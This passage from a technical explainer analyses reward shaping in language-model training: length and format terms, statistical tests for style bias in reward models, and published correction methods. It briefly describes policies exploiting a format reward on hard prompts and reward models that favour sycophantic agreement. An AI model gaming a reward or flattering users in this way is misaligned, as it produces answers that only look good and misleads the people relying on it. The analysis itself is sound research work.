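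| Model size | Change in accuracy | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | +2.6 points | 65% |
| 7 billion | +0.7 points | 62% |
| 32 billion | −1.1 points | 38% |

The two smaller models had a minimum target of 4,096 tokens, and the largest had 8,192. Liu and colleagues suggest that the largest model had little left to learn from the training problems because it already solved more than 76% of them. Their most prominent result, a gain of 6.1 points on AIME with the smallest model, equals just under two of the 30 problems.

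The length terms measure only length, but they also changed how the model reasoned. Words such as "wait" and "recheck" became rarer per token as responses got shorter. Another language model sorted the reasoning into types of behaviour. During LASER-DE training, the share of backtracking fell from over 30% to just above 10%, while the shares for checking results and listing cases stayed about the same. After training with LASER-D, the model used more formulas where it had previously explained a single idea at length. **A term for one feature of style can change several others**, and here the side effects seem welcome.

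### Format before correctness

The basic reward in these experiments already contained a format term. Correct answers earned 1 point, wrong ones −0.5 and responses in an invalid format −1. A wrong answer in the right format therefore scored half a point more than a response in an invalid format.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, analyse rewards of this kind. Let a be the reward for a correct answer, b for a wrong answer in the right format and c for a response in the wrong format. For the reasoning that precedes the answer, their gradient simplifies to

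(a − b) · ∇P(correct) + (b − c) · ∇P(format)

where P(correct) and P(format) are the policy's chances of getting each right, and ∇ gives the direction in which to adjust the network to increase them. Only the differences between the rewards matter. Making b negative so that wrong answers "lose" points does not prevent a policy from exploiting the format reward.

The simplified policy from earlier, with a separate adjustable number for each kind of response, shows how this plays out on a hard prompt. Suppose 1% of answers are correct, and the rewards a, b and c are 1, 0.1 and 0. The table gives the gradient for each kind of response:

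| Share in the right format | Correct | Wrong, right format | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.010 | +0.007 | −0.017 |
| 50% | +0.009 | +0.020 | −0.030 |
| 99% | +0.009 | −0.008 | −0.001 |

When half the responses have the right format, training pushes the policy towards well-formatted wrong answers about twice as strongly as towards correct ones. The policy learns the format first. Once nearly all responses have the right format, they earn the same format reward, so that reward stops influencing training and only correctness can raise the policy's reward further. An uncapped length bonus keeps influencing training because the policy can earn more by adding tokens until it reaches the token limit.

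Zhou and colleagues warn that a policy tends to exploit the format reward on prompts that are hard to solve but easy to format. GRPO makes this worse, because format alone determines the advantages in groups without a correct answer.

The paper's proposed correction divides each part of the reward by the policy's current chance of earning it. If 1% of answers are correct and half are in the right format, correctness becomes worth 90 points and format 0.2. This greatly favours a rare correct answer, but it does nothing when all the sampled answers are wrong. The analysis is also purely mathematical. The paper's main experiments test a different training method, so they don't show how large the effect is in practice.

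### Choosing a tone

The terms so far were meant to improve reasoning or save tokens. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used shaping to change style deliberately. They replaced the reward r with

r − λ · s

where s measures how strongly a response expresses a trait, such as a playful tone. They calculated s from the language model's internal activations instead of writing a rule for it, but they still chose the trait and its weight by hand. A positive λ discourages the trait and a negative one encourages it.

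Bhalla and colleagues trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward depends on how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's. Suppose the data favour one response by 1.1 points, of which 0.6 come from its bold headings. If the shaping term λ · s is 0.6 points higher for that response, it accounts for the headings and leaves the policy only the other 0.5 points to learn. They call this "explaining away" a concept.

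Bhalla and colleagues reversed the term's sign to make a model more playful. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, an open preference dataset, and had a language model rate playfulness from 0 to 4, with the ordinary DPO model defined as 0. As the term's weight increased, playfulness rose steadily and performance on capability tests fell roughly in proportion. They describe the loss as slight even at fairly high levels of playfulness. They also made creative writing more poetic.

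The runs differ only in the weight of the shaping term, so these comparisons isolate its effect. They show that a developer can change style deliberately with only a small loss of capability. The developer can then decide how much capability to give up for a livelier tone, which is harder when the style is an unnoticed side effect of a length or format rule.

The same method was less useful against sycophancy. Increasing the term's weight reduced sycophancy only to about its level before DPO, which was already high. Increasing the weight further reduced capability but not sycophancy. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to the data, which contained few clearly sycophantic responses outside a group of physics questions, so the term had little sycophancy to remove from the preference signal.

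Shaping worked better for refusals. Ordinary DPO on Dolci made models comply more often with harmful requests. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, adding a refusal term was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without making the models refuse more harmless ones.

In their formatting experiments, they penalised bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes in separate runs, then counted all five in the responses with a text search. Penalising one usually reduced the others as well, probably because many of the style scores measured heavy formatting in general. Scores from sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into many narrow features, had fewer side effects but also reduced the targeted feature less.

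A hand-written rule that counts tables wouldn't count emoji by mistake. But if the network represents different kinds of formatting in similar ways, training it to write fewer tables could also reduce its use of emoji.

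## How can the style bias be measured?

The most direct way to test a shaping term's effect on style is to train policies with and without it, but this also takes the most compute. Tests that need less compute can detect much of the bias before training begins.

| Step | What we compare | What we need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The order of the same responses under both rewards | Several scored responses per prompt |
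| 2 | The points each reward gives for each style feature | Style counts and a quality rating for every response |
| 3 | Two versions of one answer, such as a list and prose | Rewritten responses and people to rate them |
| 4 | The top-scoring response under each reward | More samples per prompt |
| 5 | Trained policies | Several training runs per reward |

### Step 1: changes of order

Before training, we sample several responses to each prompt from the policy and score them with both the base and the shaped reward. Because both rewards score the same responses, only shaping can change their order. For every pair whose order changes, we record how the response that moved up differs from the one that moved down in length, use of lists, hedging and correctness.

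The length penalty reverses the ranking in three of the six pairs of bread answers. The answers that move ahead are shorter by 90, 150 and 240 words, so the pattern is easy to see even in this small sample.

We can't tell from reversals alone whether the new order is better or worse. Reversals also miss changes in the gaps between scores. Within a prompt, a sigmoid changes only these gaps, so we should compare the GRPO advantages as well as the order.

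### Step 2: regression on style features

A regression estimates how many points each style feature is worth when the others stay the same:

R_ij = a_i + b · list_ij + c · length_ij + d · quality_ij + error

R_ij is the reward for response j to prompt i, and b is the number of points a response gets for using a list. The constant a_i is the prompt effect, which absorbs differences between prompts, such as recipes that score well and also need lists. We fit the equation once to the base reward and once to the shaped reward, and compare the coefficients.

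The quality term matters because good answers may use a style more often than bad ones. Suppose half the answers are correct, correct answers score 2 points more than wrong ones, and format has no effect on the score. If 60% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones are lists, and the rest are prose, then 75% of lists are correct, compared with 33% of prose answers. Lists therefore score 0.83 points higher on average, only because more of them are correct.

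Including correctness in the regression removes this false effect, but only if the labels are accurate. With 20% of the labels wrong, the estimated effect of lists is still 0.57 points. A biased measure of quality can cause the opposite error. If a language model grades quality and is itself biased towards lists, the regression attributes part of the reward for lists to quality.

The difference between the two coefficients is often more reliable than either one. In a least-squares regression, it equals the coefficient from regressing the change in reward on the same features. For the length penalty, that coefficient is exactly −0.5 points per 100 words, however badly we measure quality. The difference measures the bias that shaping added, but not the bias already in the base reward. If the reward is clipped or passed through a sigmoid, the change depends on the base score, so errors in the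 quality measure affect the difference too.

### Step 3: two versions of the same answer

A counterfactual pair is two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, in only one style feature. A language model can cheaply produce thousands of these pairs by turning lists into prose and vice versa, but it tends to change other things as well. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected spelling mistakes, even when told to change only one feature.

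Their solution is to rewrite twice. If a response has the feature, they remove it, then restore it, and estimate the feature's effect as

R(removed, then restored) − R(removed)

If the response lacks the feature, a rewriter adds it and then removes it again. Whether or not the original had the feature, the comparison uses only the two rewrites. The rewriter corrects the spelling in both.

They tested this on film reviews with a feature that should have no effect on the reward, whether a review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. Rewritten to start with a consonant, it scored −5.6, and it still scored −5.6 after a second rewrite restored the vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero. Across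 the dataset, the error from using a single rewrite grew as they added more typos, but the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

The correction assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the feature. Rewriting between lists and prose could easily violate the first assumption. If the rewriter drops 20 words whenever it makes a list and adds 20 whenever it writes prose, every list is shorter than its prose version, and a second rewrite doesn't remove the difference. We should check that the two sets of rewrites match in length, facts and correctness.

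Reber and colleagues also applied the method to several leading reward models. They found a much smaller effect of length than in a plain comparison of long and short responses, and they conclude that the well-known bias towards length may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Long responses often contain more useful content, and a plain comparison includes the reward for that content in the effect of length. A developer who set a length penalty to cancel the whole difference in reward would penalise the useful content too.

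The cost is modest. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60 at 2024 prices.

### An example with 400 pairs

Suppose we have 400 pairs with equal content, one version a list and the other prose. One person judges each pair, and we also compare the two versions under the base and shaped rewards. The results are invented:

| Judge | Pairs in which the list wins | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
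| Raters | 208 | 52% | 47–57% |
| Base reward | 240 | 60% | 55–65% |
| Shaped reward | 312 | 78% | 74–82% |

Across the pairs, the base reward favours lists 8 percentage points more often than raters do. Shaping adds 18 points, for a total excess of 26.

To find the uncertainty in the 18 points, we need to know how many pairs changed. Say the list overtakes the prose in 80 pairs and falls behind it in 8, perhaps because the shaping includes both a list bonus and a length penalty. If shaping had no overall tendency, the 88 changes would split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even split:

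z = (80 − 8) / √(80 + 8) = 7.7

Chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a trillion tries. The 95% interval for the increase is 18 ± 4.2 points. It would have been ± 6.3 if we had wrongly assumed that the two rewards scored separate sets of pairs.

The excess in the base reward is much less certain. Suppose raters and the base reward disagree on 180 pairs, with the reward favouring the list in 106 and the prose in 74. Then z is only 2.4, and the interval runs from 1.5 to 14.5 points. We can be confident that this shaping term favours lists, but we would need a larger sample to say how biased the reward model was before shaping.

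#### Testing the size of the change

McNemar's test uses only which version wins. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, use a test that also takes account of sizes. They apply it to a reward model's confidence before and after a change to the text, but it works just as well for rewards before and after shaping:

1. For each pair, calculate how much shaping raised the list's lead over the prose.
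2. Divide the average increase by its standard error to get a test statistic.
3. Flip the sign of each increase at random and recalculate the statistic, B times in all.
4. If c of the recalculated values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1).

If shaping had no effect on average, increases and decreases should be equally likely, so flipping the signs of the changes should make little difference. Pairs that share a prompt aren't independent, so we should flip their signs together. Zang and colleagues also report the average change divided by its standard deviation. Unlike the test statistic, this effect size doesn't grow just because the sample does.

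Developers usually want to test many features. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, even if shaping affects none of the features. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/10, the second with 0.10/10 and so on, then accepts every result up to the last one that passes. Zang and colleagues use a version that adjusts these thresholds for different groups of tests.

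#### Pairs and votes

A share of pairs doesn't measure the same thing as a share of votes. If, in each pair, 52% of people preferred the list, the Bradley-Terry model would put the list 0.08 points ahead every time, so a perfectly accurate reward would score it higher in all 400 pairs. The simple count would make that reward look extremely biased.

We therefore need to compare the size of the leads as well. If the list's lead across pairs follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, then winning 60% of pairs means an average lead of 0.13 points, and winning 78% means 0.39. A lead of 0.08 points would match the raters' votes, so the base reward favors lists by 0.05 points too much and the shaped reward by 0.31. Shaping therefore adds 0.26 points, which at β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of a list by about 180.

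### What these tests find without shaping

Reward models can have strong style preferences before anyone adds a shaping term. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took responses with a format feature, removed it, and recorded how often the version with the feature won. They used 200 pairs per feature and counted ties as half a win. These are some of their results:

| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Exclamation marks | Links |
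|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% |

With 200 pairs, a result within about 7 points of 50% could be due to chance, so ArmoRM shows no clear preference for or against lists or emoji. FsfairX has a strong preference against emoji, with a win rate of 15%, and Zhang and colleagues call it biased towards every other feature except exclamation marks. The list figures need some caution because the separate counts of wins and ties for GPT-4 Turbo add up to 71%, and another model's result appears as 50% in one place and 82% in another.

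OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to remove several biases. Its preference for bold text is weaker than FsfairX's, but its preference for lists is stronger. Reber and colleagues compared the two models and found that the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and that OffsetBias may penalise complexity. Testing only the feature a developer meant to correct would miss such side effects.

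Very little data can create a preference this strong. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on data without any lists, and lists won 51% of the test pairs. When they added pairs in which the list always won, making up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%, almost the same as for the shaped reward in the invented example. A developer who tested only the shaped reward could easily blame the shaping term for a preference that came from the data.

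#### Style changes that disturb a judgement

Zang and colleagues ask a different question in their audit of 26 reward models. They restyle both responses in a preference pair and test whether the model becomes less confident in the better one. On the chat part of RM-Bench, the numbers of models with a significant loss of confidence were:

| Change to the responses | Models affected, out of 26 |
|---|---|
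| Longer, more detailed version | 4 |
| Markdown formatting | 9 |
| Synonyms for key words | 20 |
| Translation into another language | 22 |

The audit can't detect a bonus that applies equally to both responses. If Markdown adds one point to each, the gap between them stays the same, but a policy trained on the reward would still learn to use Markdown. The test also checks only for losses of confidence. One Skywork model passed even though its confidence rose by about half a standard deviation after the change to Markdown.

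The results for synonyms are hard to interpret because swapping key words can change what a response means. Zang and colleagues say that synonyms and translation alter the semantic core of the response, so some loss of confidence may be reasonable.

#### Checking a benchmark for stylistic shortcuts

Style can also contaminate the test data. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built 2,830 pairs in which one answer meets a particular user's needs and the other deliberately doesn't. A reward model could score well on such pairs by recognising the style of the preferred answers, so they made three checks:

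- They measured shared vocabulary. The two answers in a pair had similar wording, but the preferred one shared 1.6 to 1.8 times as much vocabulary with the user's requirements.
- They trained simple classifiers on style alone, using function words such as "the" and "of" or counts such as sentence length. These were 61% to 65% accurate.
- They had a language model paraphrase every answer. The accuracy of six reward models changed by 2.1 points at most.

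The second check only weakly supports Ma and colleagues' conclusion that style isn't a reliable shortcut. Most reward models in the benchmark are themselves 60% to 75% accurate. And if the classifiers judged answers one at a time, 65% accuracy would correspond to about 71% when choosing between two answers, assuming Gaussian scores. However, the classifiers were trained on the benchmark's own labels, which gave them an advantage, so their success doesn't mean that reward models rely on the same clues.

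Paraphrasing is the more useful check because it tests the reward models directly. The paraphrases varied vocabulary and sentence structure but could leave length and layout mostly unchanged, so they are less useful for measuring bias towards those. Quality is another possible confounder, because people rated the rejected answers less helpful (4.3 to 4.6 out of 5) than the preferred ones (4.9 to 5.0).

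### Step 4: the best of several answers

Counterfactual pairs show which style a reward favours when everything else is equal. In training, answers differ in content as well as style. We therefore also run best-of-n selection under each reward and compare the styles of the two sets of selected answers. Both rewards must score the same samples so that we can use a paired test again.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the reward model to which they had added preferences for both bold text and lists. As n grew, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with a reward model that had no added preference. A rising share does not prove bias, because lists may have been more common among the better answers. To measure the bias, we need to know how much more the shares rise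 under the shaped reward than under the unshaped one.

Best-of-n selection can't show how far a style would spread in training, because it can make any response at most n times as likely as before, and training has no such limit. If 1% of a policy's answers contain emoji, selecting the best of eight can raise the share only to 7.7%, however large the bonus for emoji.

### Step 5: matched training runs

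For the final test, we train policies with and without the shaping term and keep the starting model, prompts, β and number of steps the same. We then compare how often each policy uses the style, how well it does the task, and which answers people prefer.

Each reward needs several runs with different random seeds. Suppose five runs without the term produce lists in 31%, 34%, 29%, 36% and 30% of answers, and five runs with it produce them in 58%, 71%, 64%, 49% and 68%. The averages are 32% and 62%, and the 95% interval for the difference is about 30 ± 11 points. Sampling more answers from a single pair of runs would not give this interval, because it can't show how much runs with the same reward differ. They can differ a lot, as with the failed run in the reward clustering experiments.

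#### Controlling for length and format

If judges like lists, a policy that learned to write more of them may win comparisons for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues describe how AlpacaEval deals with the same problem for length. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts and predicts the win rate for answers of equal length. We can add format to the regression in the same way:

log-odds of winning = θ + γ · (difference in length) + δ · (difference in list items)

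When both differences are zero, only θ remains. Suppose the policy trained with the term wins 58% of comparisons, its answers average 70 words longer but contain equally many list items, and each extra 100 words adds 0.4 to the log-odds. Then θ is about 0.04 and the controlled win rate is 51%, so nearly all of the policy's apparent advantage came from length.

Controlling for length alone leaves the judge free to reward other features. Zhang and colleagues trained policies using the reward model with added preferences for bold text and lists:

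| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO on one fixed set of pairs | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| DPO with new pairs in each round | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

The win rate doubled or tripled, while scores on MATH and on a coding test changed by less than 1.5 points. AlpacaEval's judge is a GPT-4 model, and GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured bold text and lists in the paired tests. Some of the gain may therefore come from formatting, but these runs can't show how much because none used a neutral reward model.

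Statistical controls can also hide real differences. If a length penalty teaches a policy to leave out the oven temperature, a comparison at equal length overrates the policy by adjusting for detail it no longer provides. The regression is also unreliable when the policies hardly overlap in style, for example if one uses lists in 97% of answers and the other in 3%. It's best to report the win rate both with and without controls. Another way to control for format is to remove the Markdown from both answers before people see them.

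#### Can cheaper tests replace training?

Zang and colleagues offer some evidence that their audit can predict how style changes affect a trained policy. They trained two policies with each of ten reward models, one on ordinary text and the other on text with the kinds of changes used in the audit. GPT-5 then judged the answers on content alone. The more confidence a reward model had lost in the audit, the worse its second policy did against its first, with a rank correlation of −0.88. But they chose five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, and leaving out the middle tends to make a correlation look stronger. They also trained the policies on the same chat data they had used for the audit.

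Ma and colleagues found a much weaker link. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between accuracy on their benchmark and the quality of PPO-trained policies was 0.37. With only six models, the correlation would have to be about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The least accurate of the six, which was barely better than chance, produced the second-best policy. The researchers trained the policies without a KL penalty, so the link could be stronger in ordinary training.

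### Who sets the standard?

All these comparisons need a standard, and the 52% in the example is an average that could hide strong disagreement. Suppose half the raters are new to baking and choose the list 80% of the time, while the other half are experienced and choose it 24% of the time. Together they choose it 52% of the time. The excess preference for lists now depends on whose preferences we use:

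| Standard | Base reward (60%) | Shaped reward (78%) |
|---|---|---|
| All raters (52%) | +8 points | +26 points |
| New bakers (80%) | −20 points | −2 points |
| Experienced bakers (24%) | +36 points | +54 points |

The shaping term almost exactly corrects the reward model for a beginners' cookery app, but it makes a large bias worse for professional bakers. Developers should therefore decide who the intended raters are before they measure the bias, or they could choose whichever group makes the result look best. If a product serves both groups, reporting a result for each is more informative than reporting the average.

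The right style can also depend on what a user asks for. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 sets of four responses. Each response has its own style profile, with one of five levels for each of formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Language models then write a separate prompt to suit each response. In one set about armed robbery, the formal, terse response suits a request for a precise legal definition, while the casual, wordy one suits a request to explain the term at a workshop for teenagers.

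This design distinguishes a fixed style preference from the ability to follow a requested style. A reward model that ranked the four responses the same way for every prompt would get exactly 50% of pairs right and pick the best response 25% of the time. The best results among 24 configurations were 70% for pairs and 49% for picking the best response. Reward models therefore respond to the requested style, but far from reliably. The model with the best pair accuracy also changed its ranking of the four responses in 42% of cases when Zhou and Li only reworded the prompt.

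Measuring accuracy on RMGAP with and without a fixed style bonus could also show how much the bonus weakens the reward model's sensitivity to the requested style. The bonus adds the same number of points to a response whatever the prompt, so as its weight grows, accuracy must eventually fall to 50% on pairs and 25% on the best of four. However, language models wrote all of RMGAP's prompts and responses, and the prompts state the desired style more openly than real users might.

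Ma and colleagues set a separate standard for each user. Without any information about the user, no reward model they tested exceeded 76% accuracy. When they gave Gemini-3-Flash the user's actual requirements, it reached 98% to 99%. Gemini-3-Flash had an advantage because it had also written the answers to meet or violate those requirements, but the gap still suggests that much of the difficulty is finding out what each user wants.

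## Can scores be steadied without adding a style preference?

Some ways of adjusting scores, such as Preference As Reward and reward clustering, contain no term for style. They can weaken a reward model's existing style preferences but not remove them. Removing a preference requires changing the reward model, its training data or the way a style rule enters the reward. Chu keeps the added term but learns it from data instead of writing it by hand.

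### A learned shaping term

Chu's method, MeRLa (Meta-Learned Reward Shaping), first trains a small network to produce the shaping term, then freezes that network and trains the policy on the shaped reward.

A frozen copy of the reference model converts the prompt and the response into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent them. The small network takes both embeddings and their difference, passes them through two layers, and outputs a single number S. The shaped reward is R + 0.3 · S. The frozen copy keeps the term stable because the same response always has the same embedding. When Chu used embeddings from the changing policy instead, the final win rate fell from 90.8% to 87.1%.

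Three losses train the network on preference pairs from 64 auxiliary tasks:

| Loss | Weight | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Task discrimination | 1 | A larger lead for preferred responses over rejected ones in the shaped reward |
| Entropy | 0.05 | Shaped rewards that are more spread out across a batch |
| Conservation | 0.1 | A shaping term closer to the potential-based form |

The first is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss applied to the shaped reward. The small network is therefore a second reward model that corrects the base reward. It learns most from pairs that the base reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, because the loss is largest for those pairs.

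Chu then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GRPO, using groups of eight responses and β = 0.004. The results are averages over three runs. DAPO is a later variant of GRPO. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 34.2% | 54.2% |
| PPO | 78.6% | 38.7% | 68.9% |
| GRPO | 84.3% | 44.5% | 74.8% |
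| DAPO | 86.9% | 47.8% | 77.3% |
| GRPO with MeRLa | 90.8% | 53.4% | 81.2% |

The AlpacaEval figures are surprisingly high. Chu's model scores 61.0% before any training, whereas the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only about 50% after GRPO in experiments by Li, Zhang and colleagues. AlpacaEval measures how often a model's answers beat another model's, so a weaker opponent would raise every figure. Chu doesn't name the opponent. The 6.5-point difference between GRPO with and without MeRLa could still be real, but the scores shouldn't be compared with those in other papers.

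That difference may also have a simpler cause than shaping. The small network learned from preference pairs in 64 tasks, and Chu doesn't say whether the base reward model had seen those pairs. A useful control would be to train the base reward model further on the same pairs, without a shaping term.

#### The claim that the best policy stays the same

Unless the final potential is zero, the shaping term's total depends on the finished response, which the policy writes. Chu, however, argues that the total doesn't depend on the policy.

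With a final potential of zero and no discounting, the term would have no effect on GRPO's advantages. It would also cancel from the discrimination loss, so the network couldn't learn to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. **If MeRLa caused the 6.5-point gain under GRPO, it did so by changing which responses training favours.**

Chu's formula can even produce a length penalty. For each token, it adds γ times the potential after the token and subtracts the potential before it, and the theorem covers any γ between 0 and 1. If the potential is 1 everywhere and γ is 0.99, each token contributes −0.01, so a 300-token response gets −3 and a 100-token response gets −1. With a weight of 0.3, the penalty is 0.6 points larger for the longer response.

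The conservation loss wouldn't discourage this penalty, because it measures only how far the term is from the formula. Chu reports a final conservation loss of 0.0034 and concludes that the shaping term has a negligible effect on how the policy ranks responses, but a pure length penalty could have a loss of zero.

#### The narrower distribution

The discrimination loss favours large gaps and the entropy loss favours spread, yet the reported standard deviation falls from 0.80 to 0.35. Entropy and standard deviation can move in opposite directions, since two narrow spikes far apart have a large standard deviation but low entropy. For example, two equal clusters 1.56 points apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.175, have a combined standard deviation of 0.80 but the same entropy as a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.35. The narrowing could therefore fit the entropy loss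 if the original peaks were at least this sharp, with centres about nine times each peak's standard deviation apart. Chu gives no evidence of such a separation.

The variance figures are inconclusive. The 37% reduction doesn't match the two standard deviations. Chu also reports 41% lower reward variance during training and treats this as a sign of stability, but rewards on a smaller scale vary less whatever the policy does. If training rewards shrank as much as the histogram did, the change of scale alone should have cut their variance by 81%. A fall of only 41% would mean that variance, adjusted for scale, was about three times as high.

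#### The style of the trained policy

Chu criticises hand-crafted shaping for favouring certain styles but reports no test of whether the learned term does the same. The closest result is a 23% increase in the variety of word sequences in the policy's responses, but a policy can vary its wording and still answer every question with a list. The win rates are adjusted for length, but not for lists, bold text or tone.

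The learned term could easily pick up such preferences. If preferred responses in the auxiliary tasks contain more lists than rejected ones, rewarding lists lowers the discrimination loss. Suppose S is 0.1 points higher for a list than for equally good prose. The weighted difference is 0.03, but at β = 0.004, ignoring GRPO's division, the best policy would multiply the odds of a list by about 1,800. Scoring counterfactual pairs with and without the learned term would show whether the term adds a style preference.

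### Removing a direction from the reward model

A penalty leaves a reward model's bias in place and tries to balance it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, instead try to remove the bias from the hidden state h, from which the reward model computes its score. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect examples that differ in one feature, such as concise and verbose versions of the same correct answer.
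2. Subtract the average hidden state of the concise versions from that of the verbose ones, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p, called a linear probe.
3. For each new response, subtract the part of h that lies along p before calculating the score.

If the output layer multiplies h by weights W, the third step changes the score by

−(p · h) · (W · p)

The factor W · p measures how strongly the reward model uses the direction. If it is zero, the correction doesn't change the score. The correction acts as a penalty on verbosity if the reward model rewards it, and as a bonus if the model penalises it. A developer who writes a length penalty has to choose both the sign and the size.

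Fein and colleagues tested four recent reward models and an older one built on DeBERTa, a smaller language model. For each grade-school maths question, they compared a wrong answer with two correct ones, one concise and one verbose. The concise answers averaged 171 words, the wrong ones 184 and the verbose ones 477. A reward model without a length bias should score the concise and verbose answers above the wrong one equally often.

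The older model did much better with the verbose answers. Several of the newer ones did worse with them, sometimes preferring a concise wrong answer to a verbose correct one. Developers had trained these newer models on data chosen to reduce length bias, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. An ordinary length penalty would make the overcorrection worse. Removing the length direction narrowed the difference between verbose and concise answers for both the older and newer models, without lowering accuracy on concise answers.

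They also tested whether the correction works when a reward model is used to choose among many answers to the same prompt. With 64 answers to each of 512 chat prompts, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The length-adjusted win rate of the chosen answers improved for four of the five models. For this test, they built new probes from chat prompts instead of reusing the maths ones, so a developer may need a new probe for each kind of task.

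#### Uncertainty and position

All five reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer with hedging. Adding hedging to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. After Fein and colleagues removed the uncertainty direction, the models generally preferred hedging when they had ranked the answers wrongly and directness when they had ranked them correctly.

The correction also increased the reward models' overall preference for hedging. When the original and corrected models gave their highest scores to different responses on RewardBench 2, GPT-5.1 rated the corrected models' top responses as more uncertain. This may be an improvement for reward models that penalize uncertainty too heavily. But the earlier experiment with hedging words showed how far a policy can take such a preference, and Fein and colleagues didn't test how their corrections affect a trained policy.

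The right amount of the component to remove also varies between models. In a related test, "low", "medium" or "high" confidence was appended to each answer, and the test measured the correlation between the label the reward model preferred and whether the model had chosen the correct answer. Removing the whole component raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one 8-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Removing half left the second model's correlation unchanged.

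All five models also favoured answers at certain positions in a list of options, with deviations of 2% to 28%. Removing a position direction significantly reduced this variation in three of them.

None of the corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by more than 0.8 points. However, the paper's statistical test rules out only losses of more than five points, which is about the gap between first and fifth place on the benchmark's leaderboard.

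#### Biases that remain

The method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to questions that each reward model could otherwise answer correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still scored agreement with it higher 24% to 63% of the time. Removing an agreement direction couldn't reduce this without causing other problems, such as less agreement with users who were right. Agreeing with a user is sometimes correct, so the direction contains useful information as well as bias.

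Fein and colleagues also found that reward models seem to favour or penalise the styles of particular language models. They measured how likely each of 4,800 responses was under one language model compared with a panel of others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. They class this bias as too complex for a simple linear correction. Some of the correlation could reflect quality, since text typical of a stronger model may also be better.

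Preferences for lists, bold text and emoji also remain unless someone builds a probe for them.

### A separate output for length

*ODIN* (2024) describes an earlier attempt to take length out of a reward model. It gives the network two output layers, one for quality and one for length, and trains the sum of their scores on human preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss. An extra loss is

|corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length)

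One loss is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. Another loss pushes the weights of the two output layers towards a right angle. During reinforcement learning, developers use only the quality score.

On held-out data, the quality score's correlation with length was −0.03, and its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. But the two kinds of pair below show that length still mattered:

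| Reward model | Accuracy when raters preferred the longer response | Accuracy when raters preferred the shorter response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

Raters preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. From these figures, we can calculate that the ordinary model scored the longer response higher in 78% of pairs and ODIN did so in 73%. The correlation is almost zero despite this, most likely because it pools responses to different prompts. If prompts that need long answers get lower scores on average, pooling can hide a preference for longer answers within each prompt.

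The 73% shows that a near-zero correlation in pooled data is a poor guide to what GRPO would encounter when comparing answers to the same prompt. It doesn't prove a bias, because longer answers may be better and a share of pairs isn't comparable with a share of votes.

The policies nevertheless improved. *ODIN* plots GPT-4's judgements of many PPO runs against average response length. At lengths of at least 210 tokens, the best policies trained on the quality score beat the best ones trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the latter also used clipping or a length penalty. Eight students compared policies with similar response lengths on 60 prompts per group and also preferred the ODIN policies. *ODIN* suggests that a linear penalty works less well because it can remove only a linear relationship between length and reward, whereas the two-output model also removed their rank correlation.

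The quality score can still favour lists, a particular tone or any other feature that changes little with length. Forcing its correlation with length to zero may also remove credit for useful detail.

### Reweighting the training pairs

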